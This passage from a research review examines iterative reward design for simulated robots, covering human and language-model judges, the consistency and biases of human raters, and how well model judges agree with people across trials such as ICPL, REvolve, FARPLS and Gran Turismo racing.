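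0.01 × exp(−f).

This penalty is largest when the force is zero, so the humanoid loses a little reward for being gentle. The speed term was so much larger that the error can hardly have affected how the humanoid ran. Someone watching a video cannot tell whether such a term rewards or penalises gentle movement, so these criteria stayed in place through five rounds of human judgement without anyone assessing them.

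*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports trials with seven people of the same ages and includes a humanoid run with the same mistakes. It appears to describe this trial again, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### The vote on the jump

The human-like jump had no benchmark score, so Yu and colleagues showed 20 other volunteers two videos each, one from ICPL and one from open-loop sampling, in random order. Seventeen preferred the one from ICPL.

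A person also selected the open-loop video, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on the benchmark tasks. The researchers ran open-loop sampling five times with 36 rewards each, and a volunteer picked a favourite from the results. If even 2% of rewards written without feedback led to an equally good jump, the 180 rewards would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that did. The vote is therefore fairly good evidence that feedback led to a jump the language model would rarely have produced by itself.

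If the voters had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 such votes. But the vote compared only two videos, so it doesn't show how often a new volunteer would end up with a jump like the preferred one. Yu and colleagues print the rewards from "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump", which suggests that other trials may have failed. They also found that performance depended on how varied the first batch of rewards was. If none of the first six humanoids had tried to use both legs, the volunteer could not have chosen one that did.

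### Driving, running and opening a door

Hazra and colleagues used more judges, ten in each generation of REvolve. The three tasks were driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. The researchers used only two random seeds because training took so long.

The researchers also ran Eureka with human feedback, as well as automatic versions of both methods. In the automatic versions, a formula scored each policy, and the language model received statistics on the reward terms instead of people's comments. The score for running was the average forward speed, or zero if the humanoid fell. The score for the door was the number of steps the hand took to open it.

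People who had taken no part in the searches then compared the best policies from each method. Their choices gave these Elo ratings:

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
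| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

For both methods and on all three tasks, the version with human feedback was rated higher than the automatic one. The gaps range from 46 to 123 points, so the policy with human feedback should win about 57% to 67% of comparisons. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, because every comparison moves the ratings and a rating is typically about 50 points from its true level even after many comparisons. The agreement among the six results is stronger evidence, since all six would favour human feedback only once in 64 times if the kind of feedback made no difference and the results were independent.

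The human driver's rating was only 11 points higher than that of REvolve's car, a gap that predicts the driver would win 52% of comparisons. The judges watched videos of 30 to 40 seconds and apparently saw little difference between the two. Hazra and colleagues then used the same reward to train a car in a new scene with heavier traffic. That car lasted 135 of the 1,000 steps on average, while the human driver completed all of them. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward may not be at fault. Still, the judges had little chance of discovering the weakness from short videos of an easier scene.

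The judges' contribution to the reward is less clear. The task description given to GPT-4 already specified a car that does not crash, drives smoothly, keeps to between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, stays near the centre of the road and does not stand still. The best reward had five terms, for collisions, inactivity, speed, distance from the centre and smooth steering, all of which correspond to requirements in the description. The judges' comparisons and ticked boxes may have improved the terms' weights and formulas, but they did not add a new kind of criterion.

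The best reward from the search with human feedback scored 0.84 on the driving formula, and the best from the automatic search scored 0.81, even though only the automatic search used that formula to select rewards. With two seeds, this difference may well be due to chance. Still, the human judges seem to have preferred much the same driving that the formula scores highly.

The description of the running task specified movement that was "more human like", but the formula measured only speed and falling. Human feedback raised the rating by 72 points for REvolve and 123 for Eureka, a larger average gain than on either of the other tasks. This would be expected if human feedback helps most where the formula is incomplete, but the ratings are too noisy to establish that.

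### Typed comments in 2023

In one of the earlier trials, Ma and colleagues taught a humanoid to run by giving Eureka typed comments. They kept the comments as colloquial as possible, so that giving them would require no expertise, and generated only one reward per round. Twenty students not involved in the research then compared two videos, shown in random order. One showed the humanoid trained with comments, and the other showed the best humanoid from standard Eureka, which had selected rewards by forward speed.

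A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, as the commenters had asked. The standard search also generated 16 rewards per round, so a larger search can't explain the preference for the humanoid trained with comments.

This trial is some of the clearest evidence that a judge can change the criteria, because the comments led to a trade-off that selection by speed would have worked against. But it involved only one humanoid and one series of comments. The comments also asked for something most people want from a runner, so the trial doesn't show whether a more unusual preference would have influenced the result.

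Xie and colleagues tested two rounds of typed comments on a robot arm that had to pick up a cube, place it on another cube and let go without disturbing it. The comments raised the success rate from zero to one when GPT-4 had started with an expert's reward for a similar task as an example, but helped much less when it had started without one. They mainly corrected failures, since everybody agreed on what counted as a stacked cube, whereas in the lying-down task a comment settled the goal by specifying which way up the robot should be.

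Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 write rewards without receiving any comments. They tested six movements, including flips and waving a leg, and watched 100 recordings of each. The researchers agreed that 94% to 100% of the recordings were successful, and a one-legged robot completed a backflip every time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues needed 900 human comparisons to teach a backflip. For movements with familiar names, the language model could apparently replace most of that human effort, at least when the researchers judged only whether the movement succeeded and not how it looked.

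### Ranking the gaits of a robot dog

In most of these trials, people had to wait for training between judgements. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) avoids this wait by training a single policy in advance on a family of rewards. Five numbers define each reward. Two set the robot's target speed and body pitch, and the other three indicate whether it should trot, pace or bound.

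A user might ask for a happy walk. GPT-4, which has seen examples from an expert, suggests several sets of five numbers, and the robot walks using each set. The user ranks the walks, and an algorithm fits the five numbers to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. The robot can then use the new numbers without further training.

Ranking n gaits gives n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so four gaits give six. To get more data, the researchers assume that if a user prefers one recording to another, the user also prefers any shorter piece of the first to any shorter piece of the second. This multiplies the training examples but adds no information about the user, and the assumption can be wrong if a good recording has a bad moment.

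Users preferred the resulting gaits to those from competing methods 76% of the time. A separate experiment with simulated judges may partly explain why. An expert had chosen the five numbers for each of five moods, such as happy or scared, and the researchers measured how far each method's numbers were from the expert's. The mean squared error was 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the numbers alone, 0.455 when the judge ranked random gaits, and 0.223 when the judge ranked GPT-4's suggestions.

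In this experiment, rankings without a language model worked better than a language model without rankings. The opposite was true on most of the benchmark tasks in ICPL. One likely reason is that this experiment had only five numbers to learn, so a few rankings helped a lot. Another is that "run fast" corresponds to an obvious variable in the simulator, whereas a happy walk could mean many things, and the expert had a particular one in mind. People's judgements seem to matter more when the task description doesn't make clear which quantities to reward.

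The five numbers also limit what users can ask for. Someone who thinks a happy dog should hop from side to side can't express this by ranking gaits that differ only in speed, pitch and footfall pattern. Clark and colleagues chose these features before any user saw the robot.

### Would different judges get different rewards?

In the jump, REvolve and Eureka trials, people who had not guided the search preferred its result, so other people shared the guides' standards. That agreement also makes it harder to tell where the criteria came from. If nearly everyone dislikes a humanoid that looks about to fall, a language model could have learned that from text, and a different guide would probably have steered the search in the same direction.

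The outside judges also saw only finished policies. Showing them the videos that the guides had seen in earlier rounds would have tested directly whether they would have made the same choices. In the jump trial, for instance, they might have rejected the humanoid that tried to use both legs but never left the ground, and the search could then have gone in a different direction.

None of these trials had different people steer the same task towards different goals. Hazra and colleagues pooled the answers of ten people in each generation, so an unusual preference had little influence on the ratings. Yu and colleagues had each volunteer judge alone, but for the benchmark tasks they reported only the runs' scores, not whether two volunteers had arrived at different styles of running. The closest any of the trials came to changing the judge was replacing people with a formula or, in the Gran Turismo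 work, with a model's comments.

Two studies of simpler rewards used known targets, so researchers can measure how much of the target the judges' choices convey. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot had to carry a mug upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and a person. Participants knew all four objectives, but the robot's initial reward left one unspecified (the laptop in one task, the person in the other), and the robot had ten preference queries to learn it. In *CRED* (2026), people answered six queries per task about routes and arm movements, and the researchers compared the learned rewards with known ones. Researchers can't make the same measurement when the target is a volunteer's private idea of a human-like jump.

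The same approach would work for reward code. Researchers could ask half the volunteers to favour high jumps and the other half to favour soft landings, and give the language model the same task description in every run. If outsiders could tell from the final videos which instruction each volunteer had received, the difference must have come from the volunteers' judgements. With 20 volunteers and two to three days per run, this would take 40 to 60 days on one machine, or less on several.

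Large groups of judges are easier to use when no policy has to train between rounds. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States each watched 20 short videos of a robot gesturing as it talked. GPT-4.1 wrote the gestures directly as code, without a reward function. The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune the model after every round but the last, and collected 4,000 feedback samples in total. But they averaged the ratings and had a language model condense the written comments into one description, so even this study was aimed at what people liked on average.

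The people in the reward trials were also similar to one another. Of the 27 participants in ICPL's trials, 22 were graduate students and five were undergraduates. Eureka's outside judges were students too, and Xie and colleagues judged their own robots. All of them watched simulated robots on a screen. A passenger in the car, or a patient who needs a robot's help to scratch an itch, might rank the same videos differently, and would also feel things that no video shows.

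## Studies of how people judge recorded behaviour

Two people may watch the same two videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin and prefer different ones. One person may also see the pair twice, an hour apart, and change their mind. These differences have at least four possible causes, though researchers tend to call them all noise or bias.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
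| Unstable criteria | The judge minds collisions less after 20 videos than at the start | Show an early pair again later |
| Missed details | The judge does not notice the can scraping the table | Point out the scrape and ask again |
| Effects of the interface | The judge picks the video with the higher number above it | Vary the display or the question at random |
| Different wants | One judge wants speed and the other wants care | Check whether judges agree with themselves more than with each other |

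A reward should reflect what people want, and the first three causes make that harder. Collecting more choices helps if the errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help if every judge misses the same scrape. None of the studies below ran all four tests on the same people, so many of their results have more than one possible explanation.

### Criteria that form as people judge

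Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people for *FARPLS* to find out how people compare robot videos. The participants were aged 19 to 28, and most knew little about robotics. Each first compared 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. The full set took about 15 minutes on average. The participants then watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices.

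Eight of the 12 participants knew too little about what the robot could do to have criteria ready for every new situation. One man at first thought the robot must never knock over a can, because it would then probably fail to pick the can up. Later he saw the robot knock over a can and still pick it up, so he sensibly gave collisions a lower priority. His early and late choices therefore followed different rules, and an algorithm that fits one reward to all of them will find a compromise between those rules that he never held.

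Four participants had trouble judging scale. For example, they couldn't tell whether a path was long for this robot, so they didn't know how much weight to give its length.

Iterative reward design probably makes both problems worse, because the behaviour changes between rounds. In ICPL's first round, a volunteer judges six humanoids without knowing how well later ones will jump. The winner of that round stays in the prompt until the end, even if the volunteer would no longer choose it. The language model also influences people's criteria, since its rewards determine which behaviour they see. The man in the interviews would have had no reason to relax about collisions if he had never seen the robot recover from one.

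Some researchers who study language models doubt that all recorded choices express preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to "non-attitudes", which people give when they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not have averaged out. But inconsistent annotators may hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them discards real disagreement along with careless answers. The share of flipped verdicts may be lower for robot videos, since it's easier to agree on whether a robot fell over than on whether a text is harmful.

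### Details that people miss

Lyu and colleagues sorted the features their participants cared about into safety, efficiency and the quality of the movement. Everyone put either safety or efficiency first. But a video doesn't show contact force, which matters for safety, or power use, which matters for efficiency. Participants said they would consider both if they had the information. Judges may therefore care about force even when their choices don't reflect it.

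People also missed things on the screen. One participant did not notice a small collision between the can and the table.

The researchers then built an interface, FARPLS, to help with these problems. A program measures 11 features of each recording, including contact force and an estimate of power use. For each of the two videos, the interface charts the feature on which that video is furthest from the average. Buttons replay important moments, such as collisions. The first pairs differ strongly from one another, so people see the range of behaviour early. The interface occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then shows a message that either praises the person for answering consistently or suggests taking a break.

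Forty-two new participants each judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. Half of the participants used FARPLS, and the other half used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. The last four rows of the table show averages of the participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Plain interface | FARPLS | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs judged the same way | 79% | 89% | Yes |
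| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds | Yes |
| Ease of forming criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Mental effort | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Feeling of overlooking details | 4.00 | 3.90 | No |
| Confidence in the choices | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |

A simple model gives a sense of what the gain in consistency is worth. If each answer departs from a fixed preference with probability e, independently of the others, then two answers to the same pair agree with probability

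1 − 2e(1 − e).

If ties are ignored, 79% agreement implies that about 12% of answers are wrong, so each answer carries at most 0.47 bits of information. At 89% agreement, about 6% are wrong and each answer carries at most 0.68 bits.

However, FARPLS took 39% longer. In the time it takes to judge 115 pairs with FARPLS, someone using the plain interface could judge about 160, and both sets of judgements would provide roughly the same amount of information (78 bits with FARPLS and 76 without it). FARPLS therefore has no clear advantage for a project that needs thousands of quick answers. It looks much more useful for a method like ICPL, where a few more seconds per video would add very little to the hours of training between rounds.

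In these numbers, every inconsistency counts as an error, but consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. The interface highlights the same unusual feature each time a pair appears, so people may answer consistently because they follow the chart. In that case, some of the criteria behind their answers come from the researchers who chose the 11 features and the rule for highlighting them. The messages about consistency, which only the FARPLS group received, may also have made people more careful. The experiment can't separate these effects because it tested all parts of FARPLS together.

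Participants' ratings can't show whether FARPLS helped them miss less, because people can't reliably count what they failed to notice. Those who used FARPLS reported feeling more helped in identifying important features than the other group did, but they were just as worried about overlooking details. A better test would use videos with known collisions and ask people afterwards which collisions they had seen.

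### Influencing judges on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to influence people's choices to fit the model of preference that the learning algorithm assumes. That model was either partial return, the reward collected during a clip, or regret, how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones. They used the delivery task described earlier and taught all participants the value of each move, coin and goal before asking for any judgements.

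In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. In the second experiment, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge by it, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question, which was usually "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by partial return, and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

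| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Training carried over only partly to a new task, which involved a spaceship and had different reward values. People trained on partial return still judged by it more than untrained people did, but people trained on regret showed no such shift. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired, because regret is harder to calculate and this group reported more trouble focusing. Untrained people also judged largely by regret already, so training could not increase its use as much.

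The learned rewards usually improved too, except when people were trained on partial return in the original task. Their choices fitted the assumed account better, but the rewards learned from those choices did worse than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the fact that many different rewards can fit the same choices under partial return.

A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the task with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to get people to judge by the change in expected return, but their choices shifted clearly towards regret instead.

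Except in the first experiment, the groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people who misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive. They dropped 33 of 60 participants from the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment. The 19 included nine of the 19 people in each of the untrained and partial return groups, but only one of the 11 in the regret group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

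It's debatable whether such interventions correct people's answers or decide for them what a preference means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that the interventions change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That's plausible in their experiments, because everyone had learned the same reward values beforehand. Training then resembles agreeing on how the algorithm will interpret each choice. A judge who doesn't know this interpretation can answer sincerely and still cause the algorithm to learn the wrong value for a coin.

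The volunteer in the jumping trial, however, has no list of reward values. A question about immediate outcomes might favour the leg-lift jump, which cleared the floor. A question about decision-making might favour the humanoid that tried to use both legs and stayed on the ground. The winner included in the next prompt would depend on which question was asked, so whoever wrote the question would have decided whether the attempt or the result counts. With no agreed reward to compare against, it's hard to say that either answer corrects the other. Designers could at least tell judges how the system will interpret their choices, and ask them later whether they approve of the trained behaviour.

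### A score above the video

Cao and colleagues tested their residual reward method with five volunteers, who compared short clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The test allowed up to 400 queries. The interface showed the benchmark's score above each clip for reference in close cases, and the researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties.

In comparisons like the paper's printed example, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The researchers don't report how often this happened. The benchmark's formula rewards the arm for keeping its hand near the handle and for moving the window towards the open position, but not for moving smoothly or directly, so a clumsy or indirect clip can still score higher. An experiment that treated this score as the truth would count the volunteers' choices as errors, although they look more like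 a real preference that the formula leaves out.

The volunteers could see the benchmark's number and still chose against it, which suggests they felt fairly strongly about their choices. But the number was also meant to settle pairs that looked about equal, so some of the answers for those pairs probably reflect the benchmark instead of the volunteers' own judgement. In the first experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, showing people a number changed their choices even when they were not told to use it.

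Using the volunteers' choices, the residual method learned faster than PEBBLE to open the window, but this doesn't show how well it would work for people who see only the videos. The researchers measured success by whether the window opened, so the result doesn't show whether the arm became less clumsy. The prior reward was a hand-written measure of the distance between the hand and the object, so the trial provides little evidence about how people correct a language model's assumptions.

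### People who know that their choices train a machine

People may also choose differently when they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other 103 people did, but the two groups did not clearly differ on offers of $4 to $6. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other participants would face the AI. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at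 most 15 cents.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that people changed their behaviour when they were training an AI. These people kept up the change when they were invited back, even though they were told that their answers would no longer train anything.

The motive is less clear. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. In a later experiment, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) had people train an AI that would respond to offers. Participants who expected to make offers to the AI themselves could have profited by accepting low offers, because this would have taught it to do the same. They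 still rejected unfair offers, which supports Kool's explanation and suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

Judges in reward trials face an ambiguity similar to the one in splitting money, though the tasks are very different. Judges who know that the system will learn from a video may choose the robot they think it should learn from rather than the one that did better. The volunteer who passed over the leg-lift jump may have done this, since the two-legged attempt was arguably more useful to learn from.

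### Tired or distressed judges

One participant in the FARPLS interviews called the work "incredibly tedious", and two others also reported boredom and mental exhaustion. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged stress or distress may change what people prefer while they label language models' answers. They give a plan for testing this but have not measured such an effect in raters.

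Their statistical argument would also apply to robot videos. The effects of fatigue tend to cancel as the data grows if some tired judges become harsher and others more lenient, but not if working conditions push most judges in the same direction. Suppose rested judges prefer a gentle robot to a fast one 70% of the time, tired judges choose at random, and each group gives half the answers. The gentle robot then wins 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fatigue cuts its estimated lead in reward by about half, from 0.85 to 0.41.

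Researchers could test whether people's judgements drift in one direction during a session by showing them the same pairs early and late and comparing the answers. The risk of drift is greatest when people label thousands of clips, and much smaller in ICPL.

### Telling different wants from mistakes

Even careful, well-rested judges can disagree because they want different things. If two people wanted the same thing and made random mistakes equally often, they would agree with each other about as often as each agreed with their own earlier judgements. With the plain interface in the FARPLS experiment, that would be about 79% of the time. If two people who were that consistent agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs, they must differ in some stable way.

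A stable difference between judges could still come from what they notice. One person may always overlook light contact with the table, for example. Replaying the contact and asking again would help to settle this. A person who then switches had missed the contact, while one who sees it and keeps the same choice probably doesn't mind it. Lyu and colleagues could have done this because their system could repeat pairs and replay collisions, and several people judged each pair. They used disagreement between judges to help decide which pairs to show next, and did not try to sort the judges by what they wanted.

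Averaging the judges' answers reduces random mistakes, but if half the judges want a fast robot and half want a careful one, it may produce a robot that suits neither group. Training a separate reward for each group avoids this but requires another search.

### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they chose a video is another way to find out why they disagree. In their off-road driving experiment, Nayak and colleagues also tested how much the reason tags contributed by training the reward network with and without them. They did the same with a smoothing penalty that discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

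The table shows how often, on average, annotators preferred each policy. The two columns differ in how much weight the learned reward had relative to the task's own reward.

| Reward learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 67% | 80% |

Without smoothing, adding reasons to the choices made a large difference, but smoothing alone did at least as well. Adding reasons didn't improve the ratings when smoothing was already used. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the network from fitting quirks in a set of only 350 choices, which a simple penalty can also do without extra work for the judges.

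Adding people's reasons may still have increased the average distance from obstacles. With smoothing, it rose at both weights, from 1.80 to 1.99 and from 2.05 to 2.18, as one would expect if people often gave safe clearance as their reason. But at the higher weight, the success rate also fell from 82% to 73%, and results varied enough between runs that neither change is certain.

This experiment trained a neural network, so it doesn't show whether reasons help a language model that writes reward code. A network uses the tags only as extra training data, whereas a language model given "too close to the obstacle" can add a distance term to the reward. REvolve gives its language model the boxes that people ticked, but its trials didn't test the effect of the boxes separately from that of the ratings.

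The reasons people give for their choices may also be wrong. In the language-model experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped. If people can accept a choice they never made as their own, their later explanations are weak evidence of why they chose. The paper recommends methods that make people state their criteria before choosing. For robot videos, the FARPLS interviews suggest that this can be too early, because many people don't have firm criteria until they have seen what the robot can do. It may work better to show people the range of behaviour, then ask what matters to them, and then collect their choices.

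## Comparisons of model judges with human judges

Judging every policy in a search takes more time than most people can give. In the Gran Turismo experiments, a recording of four laps lasts 10 to 30 minutes and each run trains 20 agents, so watching them all in full would take about three to ten hours per run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 policies. Writing the rewards and judging the behaviour took about 200,000 calls to language models.

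A model can review that much material, but it's a good substitute for human judges only if it picks the behaviour they would pick.

### What a model judge looks at

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lee, Subramanian and colleagues use GPT-5 for nearly every step of reward design. Their system, RDA, has GPT-5 split the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and write candidate rewards based on them. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from several rollouts of each policy, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives its reasons. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewords a subtask if necessary and revises the code to fix the failures it found.

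In one example, the instruction tells a humanoid to walk to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. One policy pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the contact of whichever hand is touching it less, so pushing with one hand earns nothing for moving the box. ICPL's jumping reward, which averaged over both legs, had no term like this.

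However, the instruction doesn't mention hands, and leaning on a box arguably counts as maintaining contact. The two-handed criterion came from a list of subtasks that GPT-5 generated and then applied as the judge. As in R\*, the judgements can only bring the rewards closer to the model's own interpretation of the task.

GPT-5 also receives the reward code and the value of each term at each step, and is prompted to use these values when scoring. Some of the evidence for judging a candidate reward therefore comes from the reward itself. These values help if a term measures hand contact correctly, but they mislead the judge if the term is written backwards, as some of ICPL's were.

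On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, although Eureka's completed the tasks slightly more often. Some of this gain is probably real, since Eureka's humanoid threw the package, which clearly breaks the instruction to maintain contact. But GPT-4.1 gave these scores, and another model had selected the behaviour, so the scores don't show that people would approve of it.

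*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini to compare pairs of numerical records of a robot's movement, without images. For a walking robot dog, these records include its speed, height, tilt and foot contacts. A neural network learns to predict the model's choices, and the robot trains on the sum of this network's output and an ordinary reward. The method produces no reward code, so it is closer to the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, with a language model in place of the human judges.

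Jian and colleagues used numbers because they found that models such as GPT-4o were slow, expensive and poor at following fine detail in video. They also assumed, rather than measured, that the judge answers at random 15% of the time. If the network predicts that the judge will choose a recording with probability P, training uses 0.85P + 0.075 instead, which limits the damage that one wrong label can do.

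The robot dog learned to step as instructed. It took 4.54 steps per second when the instruction favoured quick steps and 1.67 when it favoured slow ones, compared with 2.78 under the ordinary reward alone. Eureka produced a smaller difference, with rates of 3.06 and 2.38. Step counts are better evidence than a model's rating because anyone can check them. But people chose which variables the judge received, and without the foot contacts it would have had little basis for judging the rhythm.

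### Agreement on racing videos

In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues compared their model judge with people. They picked ten rounds at random from their main experiment. Each round had five partly trained agents, which gave ten pairs per round and 100 pairs in total. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs without knowing the model's choices, and each pair was labelled by at least two of them. The labellers had the same one-line description of the goal as the model, but judged from video alone.

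The second column of the table shows how often each judge agreed with these people. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each judge was right. It assumes that every pair has a correct answer, that all the people are equally accurate, and that judges make mistakes independently.

| Judge and evidence | Agreement with people | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, video | 78.5% | 88% |
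| Model, video and game data | 74.1% | 82% |
| Model, game data only | 71.5% | 78% |
| Model, video only | 63.0% | 67% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. With both kinds of evidence, the model agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another, and with only 100 pairs, the remaining four-point gap could easily be chance. The drop to 63% with video alone is harder to explain by chance. People judged the races fairly consistently from the same kind of video, so the recordings must have contained useful information that the model didn't extract.

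Under the simple assumptions behind the last column, a judge that was always right would agree with people 88% of the time, because it would differ from them only when they made mistakes. So the agreement between people isn't an upper bound for the model, although Ma and colleagues treat it as one. But if "good sportsmanship" means different things to different people, some pairs may have no correct answer, and the estimated accuracies would then mean little.

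The study also used three minutes of video per agent at ten frames per second, or 1,800 frames, which is more than many model judges receive. The model judges in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* received 20 frames per rollout. In a 1,000-step episode, that is about one frame every 50 steps, so a brief jerk or collision can easily fall between frames.

### A person's comments and a model's comments

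Ma and colleagues ran their method ten times with a person commenting on each round's winner and ten times with a language model commenting instead. The same model judge picked the winners in both versions.

The final agents competed in test races against 19 built-in opponents. An agent counted as finishing last if it exceeded a limit on time spent touching other cars or on time spent off the track. Each limit was the worst value from five training runs of GT Sophy, an agent that has beaten top human players using a reward that experts designed by hand.

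All ten agents from the runs with a person's comments met the limits, but only three of the ten from the runs with a model's comments did. If the source of the comments made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. A third version used a person's comments and no model judge, and trained only one reward per round. Eight of its ten agents met the limits. The person's comments seem to have done more than the larger search to keep agents within the limits.

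Agents could still drive fast when the model supplied the comments. The best agent from those runs averaged 320 metres behind the leading car, about the same as GT Sophy's 318. Ma and colleagues think the agents' usual problem was too much contact or too much time off the track.

The model may still have been able to recognise bad conduct. Its prompt asked for an objective summary of the agent's behaviour and told it not to judge whether that behaviour was good or bad. The person had no such restriction and could presumably object to a collision that the model could only report. The experiment therefore compares a person's criticism with a model's neutral description, and a model allowed to criticise might have done better.

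The person, one of the researchers, also had an advantage because the limits came from GT Sophy, an agent the team already knew. GT Sophy itself could not fail, because its own results defined the limits. Someone who enjoys rougher racing might have written equally clear comments and led the agents to exceed the limits. So the experiment shows that one expert's comments could bring agents up to a standard the expert probably shared, but not that any person would do better than any model.

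### Checking judges against a known score

Most researchers check their model judges against the benchmark's own measure instead of collecting human labels. That measure is already available, but it may be wrong.

In *CoRe* (2026), Ni, Lu and Cai had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare pairs of videos from ten manipulation tasks. It chose the video with more of the task completed 51.5% of the time, chose the other one 15.0% of the time, and gave no preference for the remaining 33.5%. When it chose, it was right about 77% of the time. With single images instead of videos, it was right about 73% of the time when it chose, and it gave no preference more often.

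Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been good ones. Ni and colleagues introduced preferences because selecting rewards by task completion alone can produce a robot that drives in a nail with the hammer's handle. A judge that preferred a clumsier attempt with the head would be doing what they wanted, but its choice would count as a mistake under their accuracy measure.

An older result shows that numerical data isn't always enough for a model to judge behaviour well. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4o mini the coordinates of a robot hand and the objects around it. The model's choices matched the benchmark's reward for only 58.2% of pairs of attempts. Many of the pairs came from early training, when both attempts failed. In one pair, one hand got closer to the button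 it was supposed to press and the other moved more smoothly, and the coordinates gave no basis for deciding which mattered more.

Tu and colleagues then asked the model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pairs for which its answer changed. This raised the agreement to 64.8%. Reversing the order catches random answers and a bias towards whichever recording comes first, but it doesn't help if the model consistently judges by the wrong criterion.

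### Two people rate 257 clips

The Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers compared people, a model and the benchmarks on more varied behaviour. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They used five-point scales to score completion (whether the policy did the task) and usually also naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected).

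The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores. Averages run from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means people and the benchmark put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple movement) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
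| Assistax (care of a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

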